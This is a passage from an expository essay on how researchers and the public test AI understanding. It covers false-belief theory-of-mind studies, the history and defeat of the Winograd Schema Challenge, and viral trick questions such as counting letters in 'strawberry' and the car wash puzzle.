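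People have rated replies by even quite weak models highly. Schlegel and colleagues mention a study in which ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, answered patients' questions from an online forum. Raters scored its answers higher than physicians' for both quality and empathy. Williams and Rosman add that this doesn't mean physicians are less empathetic, because they are often too busy. A doctor answering strangers between appointments will write briefly, while a chatbot can easily produce several warm paragraphs.

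The raters in that study were reading messages meant for other people. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked the recipients themselves. People described a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from either Bing Chat or another person. The researchers also varied whether they told people the reply came from an AI or a human. On average, Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had written to them. In a follow-up, raters found that Bing Chat had concentrated on emotional support, while people had been quicker to offer practical suggestions. GPT-5 did the opposite with the anniversary dinner, which is another sign that such differences come more from training and prompting than from ability.

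The label's effect suggests that part of what people want is for someone to care, and they doubt that an AI does. Better wording can't provide that care. But ELIZA's users felt heard in the 1960s by a program that understood nothing, so a machine that makes people feel heard may not be able to do much else.

### Sally's marble

Understanding people also requires keeping track of what they know. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The standard test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In its best-known form, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it.

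The right answer is the basket. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is, not where Sally thinks it is. Most three-year-olds make this mistake, unlike most five-year-olds. The task is useful because Sally's belief is false, so a child can't get it right just by knowing where the marble is.

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave 40 tasks of this kind to a series of language models. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that models from before 2020 solved virtually none of them. The first GPT-3 solved about 40%, the level of a child of three and a half, and a January 2022 version solved 70%, the level of a six-year-old. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), he found that GPT-3.5 solved 93%, the level of a nine-year-old. Nobody had trained these models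 to pass false-belief tests, and Kosinski suggested that the ability had appeared as a by-product of learning to predict text.

He made the test much stricter before publishing it in a journal as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each task now had eight scenarios: a story with a false belief, three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and a version of each with the two locations or contents swapped. A model had to answer 16 prompts correctly to get credit for one task. This ruled out shortcuts such as always naming the place where the object isn't. GPT-3.5's score fell to 20%, while GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds.

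The scoring alone could have produced most of the fall from 93% to 20%. If a model answers each prompt correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 16 right with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. By the same calculation, GPT-4's 75% corresponds to about 98% per prompt. These figures are rough because real mistakes tend to cluster on the harder stories, but GPT-3.5 could have answered most prompts correctly and still scored 20%.

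### Popcorn in a clear plastic bag

Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) appeared within weeks of Kosinski's first version and showed how easily GPT-3.5 went wrong. Ullman started from one of Kosinski's stories, in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside the bag, but she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the bag was full of chocolate.

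Ullman then altered small details of the story in ways that should have changed the answer. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability. When Sam couldn't read, the probability was 98%. In another version, Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself, yet GPT-3.5 gave an 87% probability that she believed it held chocolate.

Ullman made four similar changes to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. In one of them, he asked only where Mark thinks the cat is. GPT-3.5 gave the basket a 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat himself. It seems to have learned that people in stories like this look in the wrong place.

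Ullman argued that a few failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine correctly answered a hundred easy multiplication questions, such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, but couldn't do 213 × 261, we would suspect that it had memorised the easy answers rather than mastered 99% of multiplication.

This is a good argument if the failures are failures to reason about minds, but GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to things that had nothing to do with minds. Ullman first reported that, with the transparent bag, it also wrongly completed a second sentence, about what Sam loves eating. He later traced that error to an extra space in his prompt. Without the space, GPT-3.5 correctly answered "popcorn".

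In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story one detail at a time to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that the models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model can track beliefs quite well and still make this mistake, because it lacks the common-sense knowledge that people can see through clear plastic.

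People also make mistakes on the altered stories. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people on several tests. On ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones, people and models all scored close to 100%. The GPT models did badly on altered stories like Ullman's, as he had found. But when 757 people tried the altered stories, they failed half of them too. Ullman had assumed that the changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. The 757 people had one, so the same failures in a model can't show that it lacks one.

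Strachan and colleagues also showed that a score can understate or overstate a model's understanding. In one of their stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The test asks whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people on stories like this, usually because it answered that there wasn't enough information to tell. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so its original answers had been too cautious. LLaMA2-70B beat the human participants on the original question, but apparently only because it tended to assume that people don't know things. The test rewarded this habit because it had no control stories where the right answer was "yes". A humour test that includes only real jokes has the same flaw.

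### A belief, a photograph and a Python list

Researchers have begun to study what happens inside models during false-belief tasks, because the answers alone can't show how a model solves them. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined two fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. A language model contains hundreds or thousands of attention heads, small components that move information from one part of the text to another. The researchers recorded what each head did while the model read one story, copied that activity into the model as it read a slightly different story, and measured how much its answer shifted.

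They found two mostly separate groups of attention heads. Heads in the middle layers detect whether a character's belief still matches the world, and heads in later layers use that signal to retrieve either the old location or the new one.

The middle heads played almost the same part in stories about a photograph taken before an object moved, and in computer code, so they were not specific to beliefs. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so `b` keeps its old contents when `a` changes. After `b = a`, both names refer to one list, so a change to `a` also changes `b`. Knowing what `b` contains is therefore a little like knowing where Sally will look. In Qwen, the pattern of which heads mattered for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and 0.76 with the pattern for photographs.

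Sahin and colleagues then isolated the signal that marks a photograph as out of date and added it to the model's activity as it read stories about beliefs. This changed the model's answers about what people believed slightly more than a signal of the same kind taken from stories about beliefs did. The heads apparently track whether a record is out of date, regardless of whether it is in a person's mind, a photograph or a computer's memory.

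This makes it unlikely that these models solve the task just by recalling stories about Sally and Anne, because a memorised story would not help with Python. It also suggests that they solve it differently from people. In brain scans, the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs or maps. But the researchers looked at only two models, and those models may also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

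Most of the failures cited in this dispute come from old models. *Understanding Large Language Models*, an overview from July 2026, still illustrates the problem with Ullman's results for GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Sahin and colleagues cite a later study in which GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time about who believed what. That study used a program to search for stories the models would get wrong, so the 9% applies to the hardest cases, and GPT-4o is also more than two years old. Progress on the altered stories was visible by 2024. In *A T-o-M test*, an online forum post, Claude 3 Opus answered "popcorn" for the transparent bag, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 still answered "chocolate".

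The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these and should find both Sally's marble and Sam's bag easy. But Ullman's stories have been public for more than three years, so success on them would prove little and failure would be more informative. Ullman anticipated this and apologised in a footnote for "likely shooting future researchers in the foot". Testing how well a current model tracks beliefs requires new stories, true-belief controls and a group of people who answer the same questions.

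### Tests made for people

According to Kosinski, if language models pass the tests that psychologists use for theory of mind, either the models have it or the tests don't measure it. Ullman rejected this choice, arguing that a test can be valid for children but not for machines, because children learn from far less language than a model does and we have good reason to think their minds work much like ours. Similarly, we interpret "have a nice day" differently when it comes from a shop assistant than when it comes from a recording triggered by a door sensor.

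*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Kosinski, recommends testing models the way researchers test animals. When a chimpanzee seems to know what a rival can see, researchers design further experiments to rule out simpler explanations, such as a learned association, and they rely on many different results instead of a single test. Kosinski's true-belief controls and the work of Sahin and colleagues are steps in this direction.

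Schlegel and her co-authors reply on practical grounds that a chatbot can behave as if it understands and cares, and that this may be enough for a mental health app or a care robot. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a model predicts Alfonso's relief from experience, from a textbook or from a general method for noticing that things have changed, because the person who asked still gets a good answer. The view is right about any skill we can observe directly.

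But it doesn't rescue the tests, because psychologists use them to estimate how someone will behave in situations they can't observe, such as a quarrel at work. This works to some extent with people, because those who score well on tests of understanding emotions also tend to handle emotions better. The pattern didn't hold for GPT-5 and Kimi K2, where the model that was better at identifying emotions was much worse at talking to people about them. Some researchers call a related failure Potemkin understanding, in which a model answers questions that would show understanding in a person but can't apply the idea. A better test of whether a chatbot can comfort people is therefore to have it talk with people who need comfort.

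Comparing models with children of a certain age can also mislead. A six-year-old who knows where Sally will look can usually also keep a secret, tell a simple lie and guess why a friend is crying. GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on Kosinski's tasks and could pass a simulated bar exam, but it failed to account for Sam being able to see popcorn through a clear plastic bag.

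## Common sense in a pronoun

GPT-4's mistake about the popcorn was a lapse of common sense, the knowledge that almost everyone has and hardly anyone writes down. Researchers have wanted to give it to machines since the 1950s, but it is hard to test because there is no set list of what it includes, and a chatbot such as Eugene Goostman can avoid an open question by changing the subject.

In 2010 the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a multiple-choice test that he thought would be harder to cheat than Turing's. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) covers its history. Two of the paper's five authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped Levesque develop the test. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contained this sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared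 violence."

In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must be using what they know about councils and protests. They know that a council might refuse a permit because it fears violence or because the people asking for the permit advocate it.

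Levesque's own best-known example is about luggage: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" is the trophy, but with "small" in place of "large" it is the suitcase. He called such a pair a Winograd schema and set conditions for it:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Each contains two noun phrases and a pronoun that could refer to either.
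3. The natural reading of the pronoun differs between the sentences.
4. The meanings of the words don't rule out one answer. If women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, "they" can't be the pills.
5. Words that often occur together don't give the answer away. If a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going fast, a program could guess from how often "racing car" and "fast" appear together.
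6. Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them without effort.

The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" whether the last word is "large" or "small". That answer is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so the program's chance of success is one half. The same is true of any other rule that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the subject of the sentence or the noun that is more common in print. A program can beat chance only by using that word, and the fifth condition is meant to stop it from doing so in a shallow way.

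People usually score 92% or more. Unlike folk tests, the test seemed to have a scoring rule and a known human level, and to need no judges.

The schemas were harder to write than Levesque and his colleagues had expected. Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. He had to abandon one in which Tom's books are full of mistakes and some of "them" are either quite foolish or quite worthless. The problem was that people speak of foolish mistakes much more often than of foolish books. Other researchers later found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection broke the fifth condition. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which must mean the roof because people don't repair trees.

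### From guessing to 90%

The only competition took place in New York in 2016. Six programs answered 60 preliminary questions, which were ordinary pronoun problems from published writing rather than true schemas. Quartz's *Easy questions that computers are terrible at answering* reported that no program was right more than half the time, while people got over 90%. But Kocijan, Davis and colleagues credit the best program with 58%. If every question had two options, random guessing would score at least that high about one time in eight. None of the large technology companies took part.

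Most entrants had hand-written only the facts their programs needed for the published examples, and those facts didn't help with new ones. The deeper problem was that nobody could automate the supply of common sense, which was harder than drawing conclusions from it. A reasoning program from 2019 solved 84% of the schemas when people translated the sentences into logic and supplied the background facts, but fewer than half when software did that preparation.

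In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used a group of language models to calculate which version was more probable. The method used no store of facts and scored 63.7%, which they took as a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". A later analysis found that it got 84% of the flawed sentences right, those where word associations help, but only 61% of the rest.

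OpenAI's language model GPT-2 reached 70.7% in February 2019, and in May a team using BERT, a language model from Google, did slightly better. BERT learns by filling gaps in text, using the words on both sides of each gap. Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, applied it as follows:

1. They started with a copy of BERT that Google had already pre-trained on a huge amount of text.
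2. They replaced the pronoun with a gap, so that BERT read that the trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because [gap] was too large.
3. BERT gave a probability to "the trophy" and to "the suitcase" as the missing words.
4. The program answered with the more probable one.

These steps alone scored 61.9%. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, which means that they trained it a little further on examples of the task. They used about 1,300 pronoun problems that students had written under looser rules than Levesque's. For each problem, the training algorithm adjusted BERT's weights to reduce this quantity:

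$$L = -\log P(\text{right}) + \alpha \max\big(0,\ \log P(\text{wrong}) - \log P(\text{right}) + \beta\big)$$

The first term shrinks as BERT gives the right candidate a higher probability. The second is a penalty. The researchers set *β* to 0.2, so the penalty disappears only when the right candidate is at least 1.22 times as probable as the wrong one. They set *α* to 20, so the penalty dominates. If BERT gives the trophy 30% and the suitcase 40%, *L* is about 11. If the percentages are swapped, the penalty is zero and *L* is about 0.9.

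Fine-tuning raised the score to 71.4%. Training the model on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences with gaps before fine-tuning brought it to 72.5%, which is three more correct answers.

BERT's pre-training text included many sentences in which something didn't fit because it was too big, so its weights made "the trophy" the likelier choice without anyone writing a rule about containers. The 1,300 examples could hardly have taught it about suitcases, permits and college fees. They must mostly have taught it to use what it had learned in pre-training to resolve pronouns.

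That knowledge was still unreliable. In about half of the 273 sentences, the two parties can change places and the sentence still makes sense. In "Ann asked Mary what time the library closes because she had forgotten," "she" is Ann, but swapping the names makes it Mary. Researchers had already used such swaps as an altered-item test. The fine-tuned BERT correctly changed its answer only 55% of the time. An older program that searched the web for evidence did so 90% of the time, although its overall score was 57%.

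The score passed 90% in November 2019, when *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported 90.1%. The model was RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training data and longer pre-training, fine-tuned on about 40,000 new practice problems. When fine-tuned on only the students' problems, RoBERTa scored 83.1%, compared with BERT's 71.4%. Better pre-training therefore added about 12 points, and the extra practice added another 7.

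| Date | System | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's group of language models | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, without fine-tuning | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 90.1% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 88.3% |

### A harder set of schemas

Although Sakaguchi and colleagues had set the record, they suspected that language models were getting the right answers for the wrong reasons. They had collected their 40,000 problems mainly to build a harder test, WinoGrande.

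Paid crowdworkers wrote pairs of sentences in Levesque's style, and other workers checked them. Even a problem that looks sound on its own can follow a pattern that runs through the whole collection. In one pair, a monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A program can solve both by matching the pleasant word to the toy he loves and the unpleasant word to the toy he ignores, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys.

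To remove such patterns, the researchers used adversarial filtering, which uses models to find questions that are too easy for models. RoBERTa converted each problem into a list of numbers. The researchers trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 problems, to predict the answers to the others from those numbers alone. If at least three-quarters of the predictions for a problem were right, it probably contained a giveaway. They removed up to 500 such problems at a time, training new classifiers each round, until few were left to remove. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the remaining problems, which numbered about 12,000, compared with 94% for people.

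The filter also damaged the test by often removing one sentence of a pair and keeping the other. Levesque had paired the sentences so that a rule that ignores the changed word could do no better than chance, and an unpaired sentence lacks that protection. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of unpaired problems at about a third, but Kocijan, Davis and colleagues counted 56%. They also found problems that had passed the filter but fail the fifth condition, such as one in which a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them had "terrible nerves". By 2021 a model had scored 91% on WinoGrande.

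### Two years on a conference panel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, has described a conference where a panel of leading researchers agreed that human-level AI was far away. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI would not achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, on which a recent result had been between 50% and 60%, and was quite confident that no technique would reach 80% or 90% in that time.

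Yudkowsky doesn't name the event, but his account fits a panel on human-level AI held at Asilomar in California on 7 January 2017 and listed in the published programme (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). If that is the right panel, the two years ended in January 2019.

The forecast was correct. In January 2019 the best published score on the whole collection was Trinh and Le's 63.7%. In June 2019 a model reached 89% on a related set of schemas, in a true-or-false format where always giving the more common answer scores 65%. The 90.1% score on the original collection came in November. The forecast was right by five months on the looser reading and ten on the stricter one, but the same forecast for three years would have been wrong.

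Later in 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that a breakthrough had come within months of the panel, and cited a paper with a score of up to 70%. He probably gave the paper too much credit. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues list a 70% result from 2017, but it was on a modified version of the collection. The only 2017 score they give for all 273 sentences is 52.8%.

By the end of the two years, the score had risen by perhaps ten points since the panel, and someone checking it then might reasonably have renewed the forecast for another two years. The score then rose by 26 points in ten months. Yudkowsky was mainly interested in the silence after his question, which he used to argue that no sign of advanced AI will ever be clear enough for everyone to act on.

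### Clever tricks

Douglas Hofstadter, whose expectations about chess had been wrong, was more wary of this test. In February 2011 he wrote to Davis that he had always liked Winograd's sentence but that it was one type of example among thousands. He feared that a prize would attract "very smart engineering types" who would look for clever tricks and solve the puzzle without getting any closer to understanding language. Two months later Ed Hovy, another language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when his team reached 72.5%.

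*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, written by the test's makers, concedes that the sceptics were right and that solving schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, let alone intelligence. The makers had assumed that a machine would have to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people do.

In their explanation, a person who knows that large things don't fit into small containers can use this to understand the trophy sentence, pack a van, follow a film about someone packing a van, or see why a file won't fit on a disk. A model fine-tuned on pronouns may be able to use the fact only to interpret pronouns. Even when models chose the right noun, they often could not pick out the correct explanation for their choice. When other researchers tightened the scoring and controlled for flawed sentences and leaks from the training data, existing models scored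 considerably lower.

Leaked test questions are a serious concern for models trained on much of the web. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) note in *WinoWhat* that one large collection of training text contains 58% of the original sentences, so GPT-3's 88.3% may be partly due to memorization. They also reworded WinoGrande problems to put the gap at the end, and all ten open models they tested did worse. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. Memorization explained little of the drop, because few of the WinoGrande problems had appeared online. But the researchers also changed the scoring. With the old wording, they measured the probability a model gave to the words after the gap, and with the new wording, the probability it gave to the candidate answer itself. Some of the drop may come from that change. The models were also far from the best available, even in 2025.

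### What the tricks turned out to be

The makers' verdict is sound as a judgement of the test. RoBERTa scored 90.1% but could not hold a conversation, explain a joke or write a program. Anyone waiting for machines to resolve Winograd's pronoun before taking them seriously would have had to start with a system that could do very little else.

Hofstadter's prediction is less convincing as a judgement of what happened in 2019. He had predicted techniques made for "this very narrow type of linguistic disambiguation problem", and the fine-tuning fits that description. But the fine-tuning was applied to pre-trained models, and most of the progress came from the pre-training. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 were not pre-trained specifically to resolve pronouns, and GPT-3 came within two points of the record with no special training for the task.

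Deep Blue's chips were useless for anything except chess, whereas pre-training helped with almost every language task that researchers tried. On GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks, the best score rose from 69% to over 82% in the year before Kocijan's team published its result. Some evidence also suggested that practice with pronouns helped with other problems. Sakaguchi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on questions about causes and effects, which have a quite different form. It scored 86.4% after training on those questions alone, and 90.6% when it was trained on WinoGrande first. They warned that shared flaws in the two tests might account for part of the gain, but the gain still counts against the idea that the model could use its knowledge only for pronouns.

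The same method, with more text, more computing power and, later, training in following instructions, produced PaLM, which explained the joke about the whale, and GPT-4, which passed a simulated bar exam. How the machine reached 90% in November 2019 therefore mattered more than the score itself. A program with a hand-built list of facts about trophies and councils could have reached the same score without leading to more capable systems.

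People at the time could have drawn part of this conclusion, because they could see that one method was improving results on many tasks at once. They could not know how much further it would go, and some had principled reasons to think it would soon stop. Walid S. (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, replied to Trinh and Le that approaches based on data could not be serious models of the reasoning that language requires. A year later such an approach scored 90% on the schemas. He could have answered, as the test's makers did, that this still wasn't reasoning, and no score could have refuted him. But anyone who used his argument to predict what language models would do next would have been badly wrong.

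The makers doubt that any large set of short, uniform questions can measure common sense, because someone can always collect similar questions and train a model on them. They suggest longer tasks that are harder to mark, such as answering open questions about a whole document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. They also advise testers to ask about concrete matters. In their experience, a machine was more likely to make a mistake when asked about a pot knocked off a counter than when asked whether automata could be conscious.

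## Trick questions and lists of things AI cannot do

People also use folk tests to argue that machines understand nothing. Someone finds a question that a child could answer, a chatbot gets it wrong, and the screenshot spreads as proof. Nobody would be impressed by a right answer, so the whole argument depends on the failure.

### The r's in "strawberry"

In the summer of 2024 many people noticed that ChatGPT counted two r's in "strawberry". It was running on GPT-4o, which could write a working program to count the letters in any word. Critics took the mistake as a sign that ChatGPT didn't understand what it wrote.

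Before a language model processes text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model receives these numbers instead of letters. "Strawberry" may arrive as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", or as one. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. The model has to learn this from its training data, where people seldom describe how common words are spelled because any reader can see it. If the model first writes the word with hyphens between the letters, each letter becomes a separate token and counting is much easier.

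Reasoning models can do this without being told. OpenAI's o1, code-named Strawberry, got the count right in September 2024. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, some users reported that it miscounted the b's in "blueberry", but *Preguntas trampa para «ir a pillar» a los LLM* (Alvy, 2025), a Spanish list of trick questions, reports that it answered correctly. ChatGPT was sending some questions to a fast model and others to a reasoning model, which may explain the difference. The leading models of late 2026 can easily count the letters in "strawberry".

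### An object on a table

Yann LeCun made a stronger claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He believed that no text in the world explained that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, so a model trained only on text would never learn this, not even a "GPT-5000".

ChatGPT, released that November, could answer the question, and so could GPT-4 a few months later. Both models' pre-training data mostly ended in 2021, before the interview, so they probably did not learn the answer from people discussing LeCun's example.

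LeCun was probably right that few people have written the fact down. But many texts make sense only if it is true, such as descriptions of waiters carrying drinks on trays. A model that has learned the general rule will predict the next word of such texts better, so training pushes it towards the rule. Karpathy had similarly underestimated written text. LeCun's wider view, that language alone won't produce human-like intelligence, doesn't depend on the table example, and it is harder to test now that the leading models are trained on images as well as text.

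### A raven with a key in its mouth

Early image generators had trouble with compositionality, which means combining parts correctly into a whole. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. In June 2022 Scott Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to go away within months. A commenter named Vitor replied that solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with general intelligence, because it required an internal model of the world.

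They bet $100 on it. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model five prompts and generate ten images for each:

- a stained-glass picture that shows a woman in a library and, on her shoulder, a raven with a key in its mouth
- an oil painting set in a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
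- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

DALL-E 2 scored zero out of five in June 2022. Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022) that Google's Imagen had scored three. Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff mark the pictures. They gave Imagen one, partly because the basketball was more orange than red, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

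Forecasters then made the same mistake as Alexander. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90% that Chen would declare the bet won by the end of 2023. But DALL-E 3 scored two out of five when Chen's team tested it in January 2024. By Alexander's own marking, Imagen 3 reached three that December. On the agreed date in 2025, GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

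Vitor was wrong that the task required general intelligence, since GPT-4o could draw the raven and the key without it. Alexander won the bet, but he had expected a solution within months and it took at least two and a half years. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepts that Alexander won on the agreed terms but disputes that AI has mastered compositionality. Alexander himself found that GPT-4o failed when asked for a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper, with a basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He expected models to do better once they could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue. Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, does something similar by trying out compositions before it produces the final image.

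### Walk or drive

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) recounts that all four told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Within days Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, had put the question to 53 of them. His *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 chose "drive" when asked once, but only five did so in all ten later runs: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was a small, cheap model from the year before, while GPT-5.2, which was far more capable, was wrong every time. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the single try, but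 its stated reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs it gave the same reason and concluded "walk". Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% of them said "drive".

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied how models reach the wrong answer. They tested seven open models on the car wash question at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the results with questions about going to a coffee shop, where distance should matter. The models' preference for walking fell with distance in nearly the same way for both destinations. Needing the car at the destination shifted the models somewhat towards driving at every distance, but they didn't treat it as a requirement. Six of the seven preferred walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and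 3 kilometres.

The answer "drive" doesn't show that a model took the car into account either, because the model might favour driving in general. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small change, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes the hidden requirement. People chose the option that met the requirement 96% of the time when it applied and 10% when it didn't. The figures were 100% and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 92% and 31% for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 99% and 12%, distinguished the two cases about as well as people did. The human figures are slightly inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which most of the same raters had agreed.

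The models were still worst at scenarios like the original one, where an object has to be at the destination. They met that requirement 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. In a later Opper poll of 35 models, 22 answered "walk" and 12 "drive". Claude Opus 4.7 answered "walk" in an Opper poll, then wrote partway through its explanation that the car had to be there. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

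### What GPT-4 was supposed to be unable to do

In August 2022 a user of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI, asked for the least impressive thing that GPT-4 would not be able to do. OpenAI released the model seven months later, so the answers were real predictions. The table shows whether a sample of them were right about that first version. It includes the predictions that someone gave a probability of at least 80%, except for any in one long list of small tasks. This threshold leaves out guesses that people half expected to get wrong.

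| GPT-4 will not be able to… | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play an unfamiliar board game as well as an average human beginner | 90% | Probably right |
| Contribute to the core cognitive tasks of AI programming | 95% | Wrong |
| Give today's date | 90% | Right for the model alone, wrong for ChatGPT |
| Recognise a figure, letter or number drawn with text characters | 85% | Mostly right |
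| Help someone fit a reversing camera as well as a knowledgeable person could | 80% | Untested |
| Run at a reasonable speed on a home gaming computer | over 99% | Right |

The board game had to be about as complex as chess and new to GPT-4, and the human beginner would learn it from the same written rules. The author expected GPT-4 to make illegal moves. Apparently nobody ran this exact test, but *GameBench* (Costarelli and colleagues, 2024) came close. It used nine games for which the training data probably contained little strategy advice. No model matched people, and in its weakest results GPT-4 did worse than a player choosing moves at random.

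Whether the prediction about the date was right depends on what counts as the system. A model can't work out the date from its weights, but OpenAI includes it in the hidden instructions at the start of each ChatGPT conversation. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 recognised only about a quarter of single letters and digits drawn as pictures made of text characters.

Four of the five predictions that can be scored were at least roughly right, so these forecasters were not especially overconfident. But the failed prediction was the only one that mattered for how fast AI would advance. Its phrase "core cognitive tasks" is vague, but GPT-4 could write and debug the code that trains neural networks, which seems enough to count as a contribution. In March 2023, someone checking only the other predictions would have found GPT-4 about as limited as expected, even though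 it could pass a simulated bar exam.

### How much one failure shows

People make some of these mistakes too. In Opper's poll, 28.5% said "walk". If a machine without common sense always said "walk", and one with common sense said it as often as people do, the machine without common sense would be about 3.5 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.285) to give the wrong answer. A wrong answer would then raise someone's belief that the machine lacks common sense from 50% to 78%. The real ratio is probably lower, because weak models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite sometimes say "drive".

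Viral failures are a biased sample, because people rarely post the questions a chatbot got right. If a model gets 3% of easy questions wrong, someone who tries fifty has a 78% chance of finding at least one mistake to share.

A poor prompt alone can make a model fail a question it is able to answer. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 when the prompt told it to set out the situation and the task first. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt from a commercial product, it was right 30% of the time in one version and never in another. Participants in *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, a thread that predates the August 2022 one, had already warned that a few bad results with one prompt don't show that a model can't do something.

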